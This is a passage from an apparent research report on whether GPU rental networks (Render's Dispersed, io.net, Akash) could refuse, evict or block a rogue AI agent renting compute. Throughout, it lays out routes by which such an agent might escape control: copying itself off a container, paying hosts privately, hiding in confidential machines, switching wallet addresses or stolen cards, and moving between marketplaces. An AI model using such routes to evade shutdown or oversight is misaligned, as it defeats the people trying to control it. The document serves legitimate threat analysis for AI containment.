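Eviction is very likely possible too. Under the terms, tenants and the network can pause or terminate jobs, and a service that charges by running time must be able to stop them. But there appears to be no public case of the foundation stopping a job against a tenant's wishes, and no published figure for how long a stop takes. Altun's job ends every day when its work is done, but a model that an agent keeps running to answer requests has no such end point. To stop it, somebody would have to send the command, and disNet would have to receive it.

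A hostile tenant might interfere with that. Dispersed's website describes isolated containers that leave no persistent access, but its instructions to hosts warn that a job can reach anything the host's computer can reach, on its disk or over its network. The host terms also say that tenants may have administrative control of the machine. An agent with that much control might disable disNet, or survive eviction by copying itself outside the container and onto another computer in the same building. Vast.ai restricts its containers more tightly, so Dispersed's power to evict looks weaker on this point, even though Dispersed's contract is very broad.

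Hosts can reduce the danger. Dispersed recommends that they use a separate machine on an isolated network and have a way to restore it to an earlier saved state. Restoring it after an eviction would normally erase a copy left on the disk. But the foundation may audit hosts' security and has no duty to, so the protection depends on how careful each host is.

The foundation may depend on larger companies. Both contracts include a list of third-party software, and the tools that run on Dispersed's servers include packages for setting up services at Amazon Web Services and MongoDB Atlas, a hosted database. If the system that assigns jobs relies on Amazon or MongoDB, that company could stop new jobs by closing the foundation's account. Containers already running on hosts' machines might continue for a while.

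That is only an inference, because developers often leave unused packages in a project and, according to the list, these tools run the websites, which might be separate from the system that assigns jobs. Checking where the programming interface is hosted would help settle the Amazon part. A list of the companies that process data for the foundation would be better, because it could cover the database too.

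### Reaching the same machines another way

A tenant banned from Dispersed can't post a request on a public blockchain for hosts to answer. The blockchain is mainly used to handle rewards, and the foundation can put pressure on hosts by blocking those rewards. Under one part of the terms, token-holders set the rewards, but under another, the network calculates each payment at its own discretion. If a host disputes a payment, the foundation's decision is final. The foundation can also freeze RENDER tokens, which matters more to hosts than to tenants because tenants normally pay by card.

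An expelled agent could approach a host privately, perhaps one whose machine it had already used. Under the formula in RNP-021, a host with one H200 that was busy for 100 hours in a week would receive about 76 RENDER, including only 2 for being available. The agent would have to offer more than that total, and enough to cover the host's risk of expulsion from the network. The foundation also knows the host's name and address and can give them to the police.

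It would be simpler for a banned tenant to find the same machine on another marketplace. The host terms forbid other work while a Dispersed job is running, but they don't appear to prevent a host from renting out an idle GPU elsewhere. Render has supplied machines to other services. Before it opened Dispersed, Render Network used a form to invite hosts to accept jobs from outside clients, starting with io.net. A tenant using such a service would be subject to that service's account rules, so a ban from Dispersed would not necessarily keep it off Render's hosts.

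## io.net: company control and the 2024 removal of fake GPUs

Before a customer can rent a host's machine on io.net, the machine has to log in to the company's servers, run its software and pass its tests. In April 2024 the company used these controls against people who had registered huge numbers of spoofed GPUs, using machines that reported graphics processors they did not have. The number of active GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. This is the clearest case so far of an operator acting quickly across a whole marketplace, but most of the GPUs that disappeared had probably never existed, and some real ones disappeared by mistake.

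### The company and the foundation

io.net's documentation, *Overview*, calls the company io.net Inc., which suggests an American corporation but doesn't settle in which state. The Internet of GPUs Foundation supplies the tokens that reward hosts and can ask the company to cap the number of machines that qualify. It can also change the formula that divides the rewards, according to *Workers*, io.net's guide to its public list of machines. The foundation therefore has a say in what hosts earn, but the company would have to carry out any exclusion.

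The company runs nearly everything else. Its servers check logins, hold the main database, form clusters and track what each customer owes. In *IO Worker Development Principles*, io.net tells hosts they can concentrate on their own business while the company manages "the technical orchestration".

A short outage showed how much depends on those servers. On 5 December 2025, according to the outage notice *IO Intelligence API, IO Worker hiring & systems monitoring* (2025), the services for host logins, hiring, hardware tests and payments failed together, along with the main websites. They recovered within 35 minutes. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, began to fail at almost the same minute, so it was probably the cause. If so, Cloudflare could also cut off io.net's hosts and customers by withdrawing its service.

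Own Your Mind, an anonymous review site, calls io.net a centralized marketplace with a token and complains that its matching and orchestration software is closed to outside inspection. An anonymous site is a weak source, but io.net's documentation supports the first claim.

### How a machine joins and proves its hardware

A host signs in with an account from a service such as Google or Apple, installs io.net's program and authorises the machine. The program receives a token, a code that keeps the machine logged in. Older tokens expired after 365 days, and in May 2025 io.net warned hosts that machines with expired tokens could go offline. Hosts had to log in again and generate new ones. The company can presumably remove any machine from the marketplace by refusing its token, even if the hardware works.

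Once connected, the machine runs one service that manages its software version and another that monitors its health. For up to 12 hours, io.net puts the machine into trial clusters to see whether it can work with others. It also has to pass a test called proof of work, which io.net repeats every hour.

*What is Proof-of-Work?* describes the test as a puzzle similar to Bitcoin's. The machine has to find a number that produces a result with a particular pattern, such as a set number of zeros at the start. The only practical way to solve such a puzzle is to guess. If the result had to start with 20 binary zeros, for example, the machine would need about a million guesses on average (2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576), but io.net could check the answer with a single calculation. A spoofed GPU with no chip behind it can't guess fast enough, but a real but inferior GPU might, so io.net also checks that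 the machine has as much graphics memory as the host reports.

The hardware test can load a machine for up to 15 minutes an hour. io.net never runs it on a machine that a tenant is using, though it can run a separate uptime check there. The hardware test therefore determines which machines are available for new leases but has no direct effect on running workloads.

io.net can also block a machine outright. *Why is my worker Blocked?* lists several reasons, including spoofing, changing the GPUs after registration, sharing a network hardware address with another machine, and using a VPN to hide a location in a prohibited region. Mining cryptocurrency on a machine that is supposed to be available brings an automatic ban. A host who wants the machine back has to ask the company. kevindebruno, in *Worker's blocked*, a community guide, tells hosts to open a support ticket and expect staff to unblock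 the machine after 48 hours.

### How clusters start and stop

Tenants can rent containers or virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Since October 2025, they have had to rent whole physical machines through the sales team instead of the website. Partner companies supply some of the virtual machines and choose the software image that the tenant starts with. A partner presumably has its own controls over those machines, so it too could refuse a tenant or stop a workload.

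For jobs that need several machines, io.net uses a modified version of Ray, a program that divides work among computers. The machines in a cluster communicate directly over an encrypted network, and the company says this leaves no single point of failure. But its documentation also describes a tunnel that carries the tenant's connection to a machine through an io.net server. The company could lock the tenant out by closing the tunnel. That wouldn't necessarily stop an agent running on the machine, because the agent might still reach the internet through the host's connection.

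io.net can also set up clusters with Kubernetes. By default it puts three controlling computers in a separate cloud, away from the rented GPUs. This arrangement makes the control system more reliable and saves the tenant from renting extra GPU machines to run it. If the company removed only the controlling computers, the tenant could no longer schedule new programs, but Kubernetes normally leaves existing containers running. To evict the tenant, io.net would have to shut down the GPU machines as well.

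A tenant usually ends a rental by pressing "Terminate Cluster" or lets the prepaid time run out. io.net's servers manage the clusters, so its staff can presumably give the same command. As on Vast.ai, a host who blocked the company's software could keep the container running. Nobody appears to have reported io.net closing a cluster against a tenant's wishes, or measured how long it would take.

The company wants AI agents to rent GPUs. Its Agent Cloud service lets an agent search the available hardware and start containers without anyone visiting the website. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. One suggested instruction is to find the cheapest cluster of four H100s and deploy a program there. The agent needs an API key from an io.net account, which the company could cancel.

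io.net also offers "confidential" virtual machines, which encrypt a workload in memory so that neither the host nor io.net's staff can read it. The company lists government subpoenas among the dangers of ordinary clouds. A rogue agent could use one of these machines to hide its model and activities, making it harder to detect, but the machine could still be switched off. Customers must email io.net's sales team with details of their project, so an agent would probably have to convince a person first.

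### Payments and stakes

Tenants pay in advance by card, io.net credit, the stablecoin USDC or the company's own token, IO. USDC payments carry a 2% fee, which is $1.92 a day on the $96 assumed earlier for two GPUs. That is a small cost for an agent that has crypto but no bank account. io.net eventually converts all payments to IO, and hosts can choose to receive IO or USDC.

Unlike Akash, io.net does not hold a deposit in escrow, which it advertises as a convenience. The tenant pays for a fixed number of hours, days, weeks or months, and the company's billing system tracks the time left. If io.net evicted a tenant early, the tenant would depend on the company for any refund.

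Hosts also have money at risk. To qualify for rewards, they must lock up IO tokens as a stake for each machine in a smart contract, a program on the Solana blockchain that holds the tokens. The minimum is 200 IO per GPU, multiplied for more valuable models. The multiplier for an H100 is 10, so a machine with eight of them needs 8 × 10 × 200 = 16,000 IO. Withdrawing the stake takes 14 days.

io.net can take part of the stake if the host spoofs a GPU, compromises a customer's data or provides poor service. The host has a month to appeal through the support desk, which presents the technical evidence. If the appeal fails, io.net destroys the tokens. So although the blockchain holds the stake, the company evidently has a large part in deciding whether the host gets it back. Tenants put up no stake, so io.net has no similar hold on a rogue agent.

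### Why people faked GPUs

None of this staking existed in early 2024 because there was no IO token yet. But the company was already promising tokens to early hosts. It counted their activity from 4 November 2023 and planned to use that record to distribute IO after the launch.

Hosts could earn these rewards without customers. According to IO Content Hub, a collection of community notes, the team said in a question session on 3 April that it expected the rewards after launch to cover the cost of hosts' hardware in less than 18 months, even if their machines sat idle the whole time. For someone who could make one computer look like hundreds, the hardware cost almost nothing. People soon began to sell virtualized GPUs and other services for faking machines.

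Connections grew quickly in March, when io.net raised $30 million at a valuation of $1 billion and promoted its rewards. According to CryptoRank, chief executive Ahmad Shadid later said the new machines had looked normal at first, forming stable clusters and sending valid "heartbeats", regular signals that a machine is working.

io.net's own systems were struggling at the time. Its outage log, *Previous incidents* (2024), records repeated failures of payment verification in February, an incident affecting its Solana blockchain services that lasted from 2 to 7 March, and failures of the uptime system on 22 and 25 March. These problems must have made fakes harder to spot. When the service that records uptime keeps failing, an honest machine can look as unreliable as a fake one.

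### April 2024, day by day

By 3 April the team had found a way to test machines it suspected were fake. It sent them fast, heavy jobs that a machine without a real processor could not finish. io.net then marked the machines that failed as fake and banned them. The method was sound, but someone had to suspect a machine first, and whoever had made a fake could presumably make another.

On 18 April, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*, a Chinese-language report on the incident, io.net stressed that it would exclude fake GPUs. The largest wave of them arrived at about the same time. Shadid wrote on 28 April that "ten days ago" the team had seen about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect. The team prioritized identifying and blocking them, and the people behind them kept trying new methods. He described a "multi-day game of cat and mouse", according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net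 CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

The most intense work began around 23 April, if Shadid's figure of 120 hours is exact. The team removed suspected fake GPUs and installed several security patches. Two days later, three problems occurred at the same time.

First, io.net was changing its security when it took the 25 April snapshot of hosts' activity that would decide the first season of rewards. The changes cut off some honest hosts just as the company was recording who had contributed.

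The second was an attack on the company's records. io.net had left exposed a list matching devices to user IDs. According to Coinlive, Shadid said attackers used this list to change device information on io.net's website without authorisation. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that they made fake machines appear in the public list. Shadid said they had not gained access to the GPUs themselves.

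The third problem was that the patches accidentally removed real machines from the count along with the fakes. The patches included a new firewall, and some hosts had to restart their machines and update io.net's program before they could rejoin. Until they did, their machines could not reach the uptime API, which io.net used to check that machines were available. ABMedia reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, or about 98%.

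On 27 April Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive known for a drug-pricing scandal, publicly asked how many GPUs io.net had and listed four different answers, which Chainspot reproduces. Others also struggled to verify the company's numbers, and Tim Copeland, an editor at The Block, pointed to what looked like manipulation of news about the project. Company executives blamed the attack. io.net's chief strategy officer, known as Hushky, admitted that they had "fucked up" but suggested that Shkreli had a personal motive, after someone claimed that he might be launching a competing product.

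Shadid published his post-mortem the next day. He apologised, called much of the criticism reasonable, and said the infrastructure was fully operational, although GPU supply might be lower for a while. He promised a second season of rewards in May and insisted that the token was still on schedule.

Coinlive later reported that io.net had postponed the launch until it had fixed the faults, and expected to spend about two weeks reconnecting hosts. The company also promised to publish its proof-of-work logs and a list of known problems. The first regular token rewards for hosts came on 25 June.

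### How many GPUs there were

The published counts differ by a factor of more than 200, mostly because they measured different things.

| Count | What it measured | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 million | Fake GPUs that tried to connect around 18 April | Shadid |
| 564,306 | The largest total Shkreli found for the network | Shkreli; Protos gives "over half a million" nodes |
| About 600,000 | Active GPU connections before the patches | ABMedia |
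| 120,000 | Nodes that io.net's tests had marked as verified, a number that cheats had also inflated | Shadid, according to Protos |
| 69,415 | A published figure that never seemed to change | Shkreli |
| About 12,000 | Real, active GPUs that could join a cluster | Shadid, according to Protos |
| 11,107 | GPUs that Shkreli counted by hand in the public list | Shkreli |
| About 10,000 | Active GPU connections after the patches | ABMedia |
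| 7,648 | GPUs that Shkreli found when he tried to rent some | Shkreli |

The 1.8 million were attempts to connect, and one program could have made many of them, so the figure can exceed the number of machines on the network. Only io.net could have counted the attempts. The figures of 564,306 and 600,000 are probably two versions of the same total, which included every machine io.net's system accepted as connected.

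The 120,000 figure is the most worrying for anyone relying on io.net's checks, because those machines had passed a test. If 12,000 of them were real, nine in ten "verified" nodes were not usable GPUs. That ratio is only rough, because the two figures may be from different times and a node can contain several GPUs.

Shkreli may have had a reason to attack the company, but his hand count was only about 7% below the figure Shadid eventually gave. Shkreli found fewer GPUs, 7,648, when he tried to rent them, perhaps because customers were already using some or because some machines weren't ready to join a cluster.

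However, the 12,000 figure doesn't show how many real GPUs io.net had before the purge, because it would leave out those of any honest host who hadn't restarted. The company set aside two weeks for reconnecting hosts, which suggests there were quite a few. Nobody has published a breakdown of the missing 590,000 into fakes, honest machines and duplicates.

The post-mortem also favours the company in places. Shadid blamed the false numbers on an attack, probably correctly, but io.net had benefited from them while raising money and attracting hosts. His admission that only about 12,000 GPUs were real is more credible than the rest, because it embarrassed the company and Shkreli's count supports it.

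### Using the same method against a tenant

io.net didn't need the hosts' consent to make the cut, and no account of the incident mentions a vote. It changed an interface on its own servers, and machines that couldn't use it dropped out of the active count. The whole effort took about ten days, from the spike to the post-mortem. Much of that time went into telling real machines from fake ones, a step the patches partly bypassed by shutting out both.

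A machine that disappeared from the count because it could no longer report its uptime might have kept running a tenant's container. The accounts of the incident don't mention what happened to customers' jobs, but there were few customers to affect. Hushky said at the time that the network was serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month. If those were GPU-hours, an average of 14 to 139 GPUs were in use over the 720 hours in April, which is at most about 1% of the 12,000 real ones. The incident showed that io.net could refuse machines on a huge scale, but it hardly tested whether the company could evict tenants.

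Spoofed GPUs were also easier for io.net to identify than a rogue agent would be, because they fail a test that real GPUs pass. No similar test separates a rogue agent from a start-up running the same language model, so io.net, like Vast.ai and Render, would probably need a complaint from outside to know which account to close.

io.net would also have different motives when dealing with a rogue agent. The fake GPUs diluted honest hosts' rewards and damaged the company's reputation just before it planned to launch a token, so it had strong reasons to act without being forced. A rogue agent that paid its bills would bring in income until it caused trouble. The 2024 removal is therefore poor evidence of how quickly io.net would act against a customer, though it is good evidence that the company can change its whole network when it wants to.

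io.net could try to reuse the method against the agent by issuing an update that made every host's machine reject the agent's container, then disconnecting any machine that failed to install it. Honest hosts would again drop off the marketplace until they updated, and the agent could get around the rule by repackaging its program. A machine whose host ignored the update might also keep running the old copy. Closing the agent's account and stopping its clusters would be faster and do much less damage, so the network-wide method makes sense only if io.net can't tell which accounts the agent is using.

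### What changed afterwards

io.net made faking machines much more expensive. The minimum stake now applies to every GPU that earns rewards, so 1.8 million spoofed GPUs would need at least 360 million IO, or 72% of all the tokens that existed at launch. A host must also have five hours of good uptime before each reward, and io.net tests the machine again just before deciding who gets paid.

Later in 2024 the company announced plans for stricter hardware tests and identity checks on business hosts. It also planned with FLock, an AI training network, to verify hosts by having them complete training tasks. InvestingCube's *FLock and Io.net Partner on “Proof of AI” for Decentralized Compute Verification* describes this as a way to make use of the computing power spent on verification. A training task would also show more directly than a puzzle that a machine can do the work customers want.

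The strongest check is on the confidential virtual machines. Their Nvidia H200 GPUs contain cryptographic keys from the factory. A tenant can have the chip sign a fresh challenge, which software can't easily imitate, and check the signature against Nvidia's certificates. This protects tenants from dishonest hosts but doesn't identify tenants who are dishonest themselves.

io.net has continued to exclude whole classes of machine. On 5 July 2024 it stopped rewarding Threadrippers, a family of powerful AMD processors, after reports that cheats were trying to register fake ones. Honest owners lost their rewards as well. In April 2025 it gave hosts with Apple's M2 Pro, Max and Ultra computers less than three weeks to replace them with M4 models before it ended support. That was a planned upgrade with no connection to fraud, but it shows again that the company decides which hardware can take part.

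The gap between registered and working machines hasn't closed. Own Your Mind counts 327,000 registered GPUs and about 6,720 verified as active each day, and treats the registered total as inflated. Some of the gap could be old registrations from hosts who have left. If the lower figure is right, io.net has fewer working GPUs than the 12,000 it reported after the purge.

### Keeping a tenant off io.net

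io.net can refuse any new lease made through its marketplace. Every rental starts with an account on its servers, and an agent using Agent Cloud depends on the company just as much as a person using the website does.

io.net can very probably evict a tenant as well. Its backend already ends clusters when customers ask, and a stop command should work on any connected machine where io.net's software is running normally. The command could fail if a host deliberately blocks that software, or if the machine belongs to a partner whose hardware io.net may not control directly.

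Keeping the tenant from returning is harder. Customers can sign up through Google, GitHub, X and several other services, or with an email address and a one-time password, and they can pay in crypto. An agent banned under one name could try another, much as the makers of fake GPUs did in 2024. io.net eventually made it harder for those people to return by requiring a stake and hourly hardware tests. The nearest equivalent for tenants would be a large deposit or an identity check, but either would also put off some honest customers the company is trying to attract.

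A banned tenant can't bypass io.net by sending requests to its hosts over a blockchain, because the company's own servers match tenants with hosts. The tenant could still rent from a host privately, and might find the same hardware for rent elsewhere, since io.net's partners may rent out their machines directly and Render has offered its own hosts work from io.net.

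## Akash: what Overclock Labs controls and what the blockchain keeps open

On the other three marketplaces, every ordinary rental goes through the operator's servers. Akash also lets tenants bypass its operator, Overclock Labs, which created the network and still leads its development. A tenant with its own cryptographic keys can order a machine, choose a host and pay on a public blockchain. Overclock Labs can't refuse the order or stop the workload, but the host can do both. Many customers instead rent through the company's website, where the company signs transactions for them and has about as much power over them as Vast.ai has over its customers.

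The name "Akash" can mean either the company or the network. In Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, a service for owners of home computers, "Akash" means Overclock Labs Inc. and "Akash Network" means the blockchain marketplace. So a claim that Akash can't block anyone may be true of the network but not the company.

### A lease from the command line

The most direct way to rent is with a command-line tool, which a program can use as easily as a person typing commands. Akash's guide covers the whole process, though it uses an older version of the tool.

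The tenant first creates a key and a matching blockchain address on its own computer. It then needs AKT, the network's token, which it can buy on an exchange or get by swapping another cryptocurrency. According to the guide, the deposit must be at least 0.5 AKT, worth about 30 cents in early November 2026.

Next, the tenant writes a short file describing the container, the hardware it needs and the price the tenant will pay. The tenant signs a transaction based on this file and sends it to a node, one of the computers that keep a copy of the blockchain. The transaction puts the deposit into escrow and publishes an order. Hosts can then submit bids, which expire after five minutes. The tenant signs another transaction to accept a bid, and the lease begins.

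Once the blockchain has matched the two sides, the tenant starts the workload by sending the host a manifest, a file that specifies which container to download and how to run it. The manifest goes directly to the host without passing through the blockchain or the company.

The host starts drawing on the escrow as soon as the lease exists, even if the manifest hasn't arrived. The host charges per block, which is a batch of transactions that the blockchain adds about every five seconds. Two A100s at the $96 a day assumed earlier would cost about half a cent per block.

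Overclock Labs matters here mainly because it publishes files that tenants use. Tenants following the guide download the tool and a list of nodes from the project's GitHub pages, which the company presumably controls. If the company removed these files, a tenant could still use an existing copy of the tool and the address of any working node. The sample order includes a line that limits it to hosts a named auditor has vouched for, but the tenant can delete that line.

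None of these steps requires an email address, a payment card or a human. An agent that already had some AKT could complete all of them, provided a host was willing to bid.

### How a host refuses or evicts a tenant

A host refuses a tenant by not bidding. To evict one, it closes the bid that won the lease. According to Akash's *Lease Management*, the host sends a transaction that identifies the tenant and the lease, and signs it with its own key. It doesn't need the consent of the tenant or of Overclock Labs. The lease should end within seconds, and the host's software should then remove the workload. The guide tells hosts to check that the workload is gone, because a lease can be closed on the blockchain while its container still occupies the machine.

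The host must also choose one of four reasons: an unstable workload or environment, a planned shutdown, a tenant who didn't send the manifest in time, or "unspecified". None covers abuse. A host that evicted a rogue agent would probably choose "unspecified", so other hosts would not learn about the abuse from the public record.

Some leases have a reclamation window, which apparently gives the tenant time to move before the host takes the machine back. The blockchain rejects any attempt by the host to close such a lease before the deadline. But the host still owns the computer, and the blockchain cannot stop it from deleting the container or unplugging the machine. A host that does this might lose income or reputation.

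An agent's access therefore depends on how many hosts are willing to serve it, and Akash doesn't have many. Nanos, Nishball and Patel mention "a supposed 64 active providers" in *Akash Network*. They found no H100 or H200 to rent, and when they ordered smaller GPUs, they waited hours without receiving a bid. An agent that needs an 80-gigabyte GPU could choose among only some of those hosts, so a few dozen refusals at most could keep it off the network.

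The difficulty is recognising the agent. The guide for hosts mentions automated rules that allow or deny particular tenants, but a list of banned addresses would soon be out of date because an agent can create new addresses for free. Hosts can also see which container a tenant asks them to run, though the agent could repackage its program. Payments may be a better clue because the blockchain is public. If the agent moved money directly from a banned address to a new one, anybody could trace it.

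Hosts also have a financial reason to accept tenants. About 40% of Akash's GPUs were idle in 2025, and a host with an idle machine gives up income when it turns away a paying tenant.

Overclock Labs could try to stop hosts from serving certain tenants by releasing a version of the host software that ignored those tenants. Each host would still decide whether to install it. The code is open, so hosts who objected could remove the restriction and keep using the rest.

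### Console and its managed wallets

A customer of Akash Console, the company's website, pays by card and gets a managed wallet. The same order, bids and lease appear on the blockchain, but the customer never sees a key. Console signs the transactions for these customers, as Beauchamp explains in *Introducing Console Air*. Akash's *Console Air onboarding* calls this arrangement "custodial".

Whoever signs transactions for a tenant can also close the tenant's deployments. Overclock Labs could therefore evict a Console customer by signing the closing transaction from the customer's managed wallet, without asking the customer or the host. The company already runs a system that closes trial deployments after 24 hours. Closing a paying customer's deployment for misconduct would be technically very similar, though there appears to be no public case of the company doing so.

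Disabling the customer's login would be slower, because the workload could continue until the escrow ran out. A $96 balance would keep two GPUs running for another day. Console can also top up a card customer's escrow automatically, according to Akash's *Product* page, so the company would have to turn that off too.

Programs can rent in the same way through the Console API. Akash's *Console API for Managed Wallet Users* says the company designed it for card customers who want to add and remove machines as demand changes. Akash's instructions require a Console account and a balance of at least $5. A rogue agent with a stolen card might find this convenient, but it would lose the main advantage Akash offers it, because the company could close the account and shut down everything running under it.

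To return, the agent would need another email address and another card. The card is the bigger obstacle, because the payment company also checks it and the real owner may report it stolen. A new account's free credit may be only $1, the figure in the Console Air guide, though Javed reported $100. If the $1 figure is current, the credit would pay for half an hour on one A100 at the assumed price.

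Until May 2026, Console also served customers who signed with their own wallets. The company then moved them to Console Air, an open-source program that users can run on their own computers. Akash's *Console Split*, the plan for the change, promises "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". The company scheduled the wallet functions to be removed from its own site on 18 May, and Beauchamp assured customers that the change would not affect their existing leases. Overclock Labs could thus close its website to these customers without being able to end their leases.

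Console Air keeps some connection to the company because, under the plan, both programs can get information about hosts and prices from the company's servers. Losing that service would inconvenience Console Air users, but an agent could read bids directly from the blockchain.

It is hard to tell how much of Akash's business goes through managed wallets. The split plan, from April 2026, attributes over 85% of spending on Console to card customers, but this leaves out tenants who use the command line or other software. The company would control the wallets behind at least 85% of the network's spending if Console handled all of it, and about 43% if Console handled half. There seems to be no published figure for the share of leases, which could be quite different because one large customer may spend as much as hundreds of small ones.

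### AkashML and Homenode

AkashML sells answers from AI models instead of time on a machine. The company launched it in late November 2025 with open models such as Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3, according to Akash's *Q4 2025 Report*. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* puts its traffic at 1.7 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model sellers.

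An agent based on one of these models could keep its files on a cheap server and pay AkashML to run the model. The company could stop this by rejecting the agent's requests, without having to find or evict the agent. If the requests came through OpenRouter, the company might need OpenRouter's help to tell one customer from another. But the models are open, so the agent could pay another provider to run the same one. An agent that ran on weights stolen from a developer would need to rent a GPU, because AkashML would not have its model.

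Akash's *Terms of Service* (2025) for AkashChat, its chat service, let the company review content, suspend accounts that show suspicious activity and limit anonymous users by IP address. These terms give a rough idea of the powers it may have reserved over AkashML.

Homenode, which opened in beta in early 2026, lets people who own Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards rent them out through a regional cluster. To join, the owner provides a name, an email address and a wallet address.

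The February 2026 terms exclude anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list and people from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and certain occupied regions of Ukraine. Owners must declare that they are not in any of these groups. The company does not promise in the terms to check these declarations, though sanctions law may require some checking.

The company can suspend or terminate an account without notice, "with or without cause, and for any or no reason". It can also remove the owner's devices, and it can stop paying rewards on grounds that include spoofed hardware, VPNs and poor uptime. Anyone it removes may not use the service again. They would have little to gain by suing, since the contract sends most disputes to arbitration and limits the company's liability to the greater of $100 or six months of payments.

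These rules apply to hosts, but Homenode may also give the company direct control over some tenants. The terms don't clearly state who runs the regional clusters. If Overclock Labs does, it presumably holds the keys used to bid for work for all the home machines in a cluster. It could then refuse an agent's order or close its lease like any other host, even if the agent had rented from the command line. The effect would be limited for now, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, less than a third as much as the A100 in the earlier example, and can fit only a small or heavily compressed model.

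An owner who lost access to Homenode could presumably install the ordinary host software and offer the same computer on Akash directly. The company would still have some information about the owner, because Homenode's *Privacy Policy* covers IP addresses, wallet addresses and details of each device. The policy also allows the company to give information to public authorities, including foreign ones.

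### What token-holders could vote to do

People who stake AKT, locking up their tokens in support of a validator, can vote on changes to the network. If they don't vote, their validator normally votes on their behalf. A successful vote can authorise a new version of the blockchain's software, which validators then have to install.

For example, the proposal for the Mainnet 14 upgrade specified block 23,939,793. In *Akash Mainnet 14*, Murty expected the network to reach that block at 13:23 UTC on 28 October 2025. On blockchains of this type, the old software stops when it reaches the chosen block. The network restarts once validators with more than two-thirds of the staked tokens are running the new version.

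A software upgrade could target a single tenant by closing its leases, freezing its escrow and rejecting new orders from its address. Hosts' machines would then remove the tenant's containers, as they do whenever a lease ends. Developers would first have to write this feature. Akash's December 2025 description of the blockchain lists modules for deployments, leases and escrow, but none for blocking an account.

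It would also take time. The network's vote on moving its token lasted a week, ending on 2 November 2026. Mainnet 14 introduced expedited proposals for emergencies. In the standard Cosmos software that Akash is built on, an expedited vote lasts one day by default and needs two-thirds support instead of a simple majority, though each network can change these settings. Even after a one-day vote, the validators would still have to install the upgrade.

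Akash's developers could also get new software to the validators privately and more quickly. In March 2026 validators received a security fix as a binary, a finished program without readable source code, before its public release. Developers often do this because publishing the code would show attackers where the flaw was. Validators would probably be more reluctant to install a secret program that blocked a customer, because a security fix protects all of them, while blocking somebody's account would be controversial. They would also have to trust the developers about what the program did.

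### How many validators could block an account

Validators could also block an address without a governance vote or an upgrade. They take turns proposing blocks, roughly in proportion to the tokens staked with them, and each block needs votes from validators who together have more than two-thirds of the stake.

An agent's transactions would still get through if most validators only left them out of the blocks they propose. If validators with 90% of the stake did this but voted normally on other validators' blocks, the remaining validators would still propose about one block in ten, so the agent would wait around ten blocks, or 50 seconds, for each transaction.

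To keep the agent out, validators would have to reject every block that contained one of its transactions. A group with a third of the stake could do this, because the other validators couldn't reach the required majority without it. Each rejection would briefly pause the network until a validator proposed a block without the agent's transactions. A group with more than two-thirds of the stake could more easily overcome resistance, because it could approve blocks without the other validators.

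If all of Akash's 100 or so validators had equal stakes, 34 of them could block an account. The real number is probably smaller, because stake is usually concentrated in the largest validators. Validators would risk little by taking part, because in the December 2025 description, each has to sign only 5% of the blocks over about 41 hours and loses none of its stake if it signs fewer.

If the validators blocked the agent's address, its container would keep running and the host could keep drawing on the escrow. Since Mainnet 14, anyone can add money to a deployment, so another wallet could pay for it if the blocked one could not. The agent could also place its next order from a new address, which the validators would have to find and agree to block too.

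There appears to be no public case of Akash's validators trying this. Juno, another blockchain built with the Cosmos software, went further in 2022, when its token-holders voted to take most of one large investor's tokens after accusing the investor of abusing a giveaway. Validators installed an upgrade that moved the tokens, but a copying mistake sent them to an address that nobody controlled. The case is evidence that a community can single out one account, but the dispute took weeks and the target was a known investor with a fixed address.

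### Leaving Akash's own blockchain

Akash plans to give up these validators. In October 2025 its founder, Greg Osuri, announced that the network would leave its own blockchain. The Block reported that he already considered Solana a "strong contender" to replace it. In December Overclock Labs formally invited proposals from other blockchains, arguing that running a separate one tied up too much AKT in staking and took developers away from the marketplace. The company made itself the main judge of the proposals, although token-holders would have to approve the move.

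They approved the first stage on 2 November 2026. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reports 97.3% support on a turnout of 69.4%. Holders have two years to exchange their AKT for the same number of new tokens on Solana, and they can't exchange them back. Daodu expected the new token within two to three weeks, after two audits. The title of Akash's November recap, "AKT on Solana, and an easier first deploy", suggests that it arrived roughly on time.

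The vote covered only the token. Akash (2026) announced the same day that the migration would bring its marketplace to Solana, but that needs another proposal, and there is no date for it. The plan includes a trial network with at least 25 hosts for at least six weeks, then a 14-day rehearsal. Even if the trial had begun the day after the vote, the marketplace could not have moved before the end of December. For now, orders, leases and escrow remain on Akash's own blockchain.

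The first stage could nevertheless make it easier to block an account. Daodu's figures imply that about 89 million AKT were staked at the time of the vote, if the turnout refers to staked tokens. To block an account, a group would need a third of that, or about 30 million AKT, worth around $18 million at the early November price of $0.61. As holders move to Solana, they will presumably withdraw some of their stake. If they withdrew half of the total stake, the group would need only 15 million AKT.

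Moving the marketplace itself to Solana would have mixed effects. Solana's validators process transactions for many unrelated services and would have little reason to act against one Akash customer. Akash would also save money, since it expects to pay 0.075 SOL (about $7) a day in fees for the whole marketplace instead of supporting its own validators.

But Solana programs often have an upgrade key, and whoever holds it can change the program without asking the validators. If Overclock Labs held the key to the marketplace program, it could add a list of banned tenants in minutes. If a group of token-holders or developers shared the key, several of them would have to agree to the change. If the developers gave up the key permanently, nobody could change the program, even to repair it.

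Tokens on Solana can have a similar key for freezing individual accounts, which is presumably how the Render Foundation can freeze RENDER. Who holds these keys could therefore affect Overclock Labs' power over tenants more than the change of blockchain does. The company asked bidders in its request for proposals not to introduce "centralization risks or onerous permissioning", but a poorly controlled upgrade key could create both.

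### Answers for the protocol and for the company

The four questions about operators have different answers for the protocol (the rules the blockchain enforces) and for the services Overclock Labs runs on top of it.

| Question | The protocol | The company's services |
|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse a new lease? | Overclock Labs can't. Hosts can decline to bid, and validators with a third of the stake could block an address. | Yes. Console can close an account or refuse to sign. |
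| Can it evict? | The host can, usually within seconds. An upgrade could too, but would probably take days. | Yes on Console, by signing the closure. AkashML can stop answering. Homenode probably can if the company runs the clusters. |
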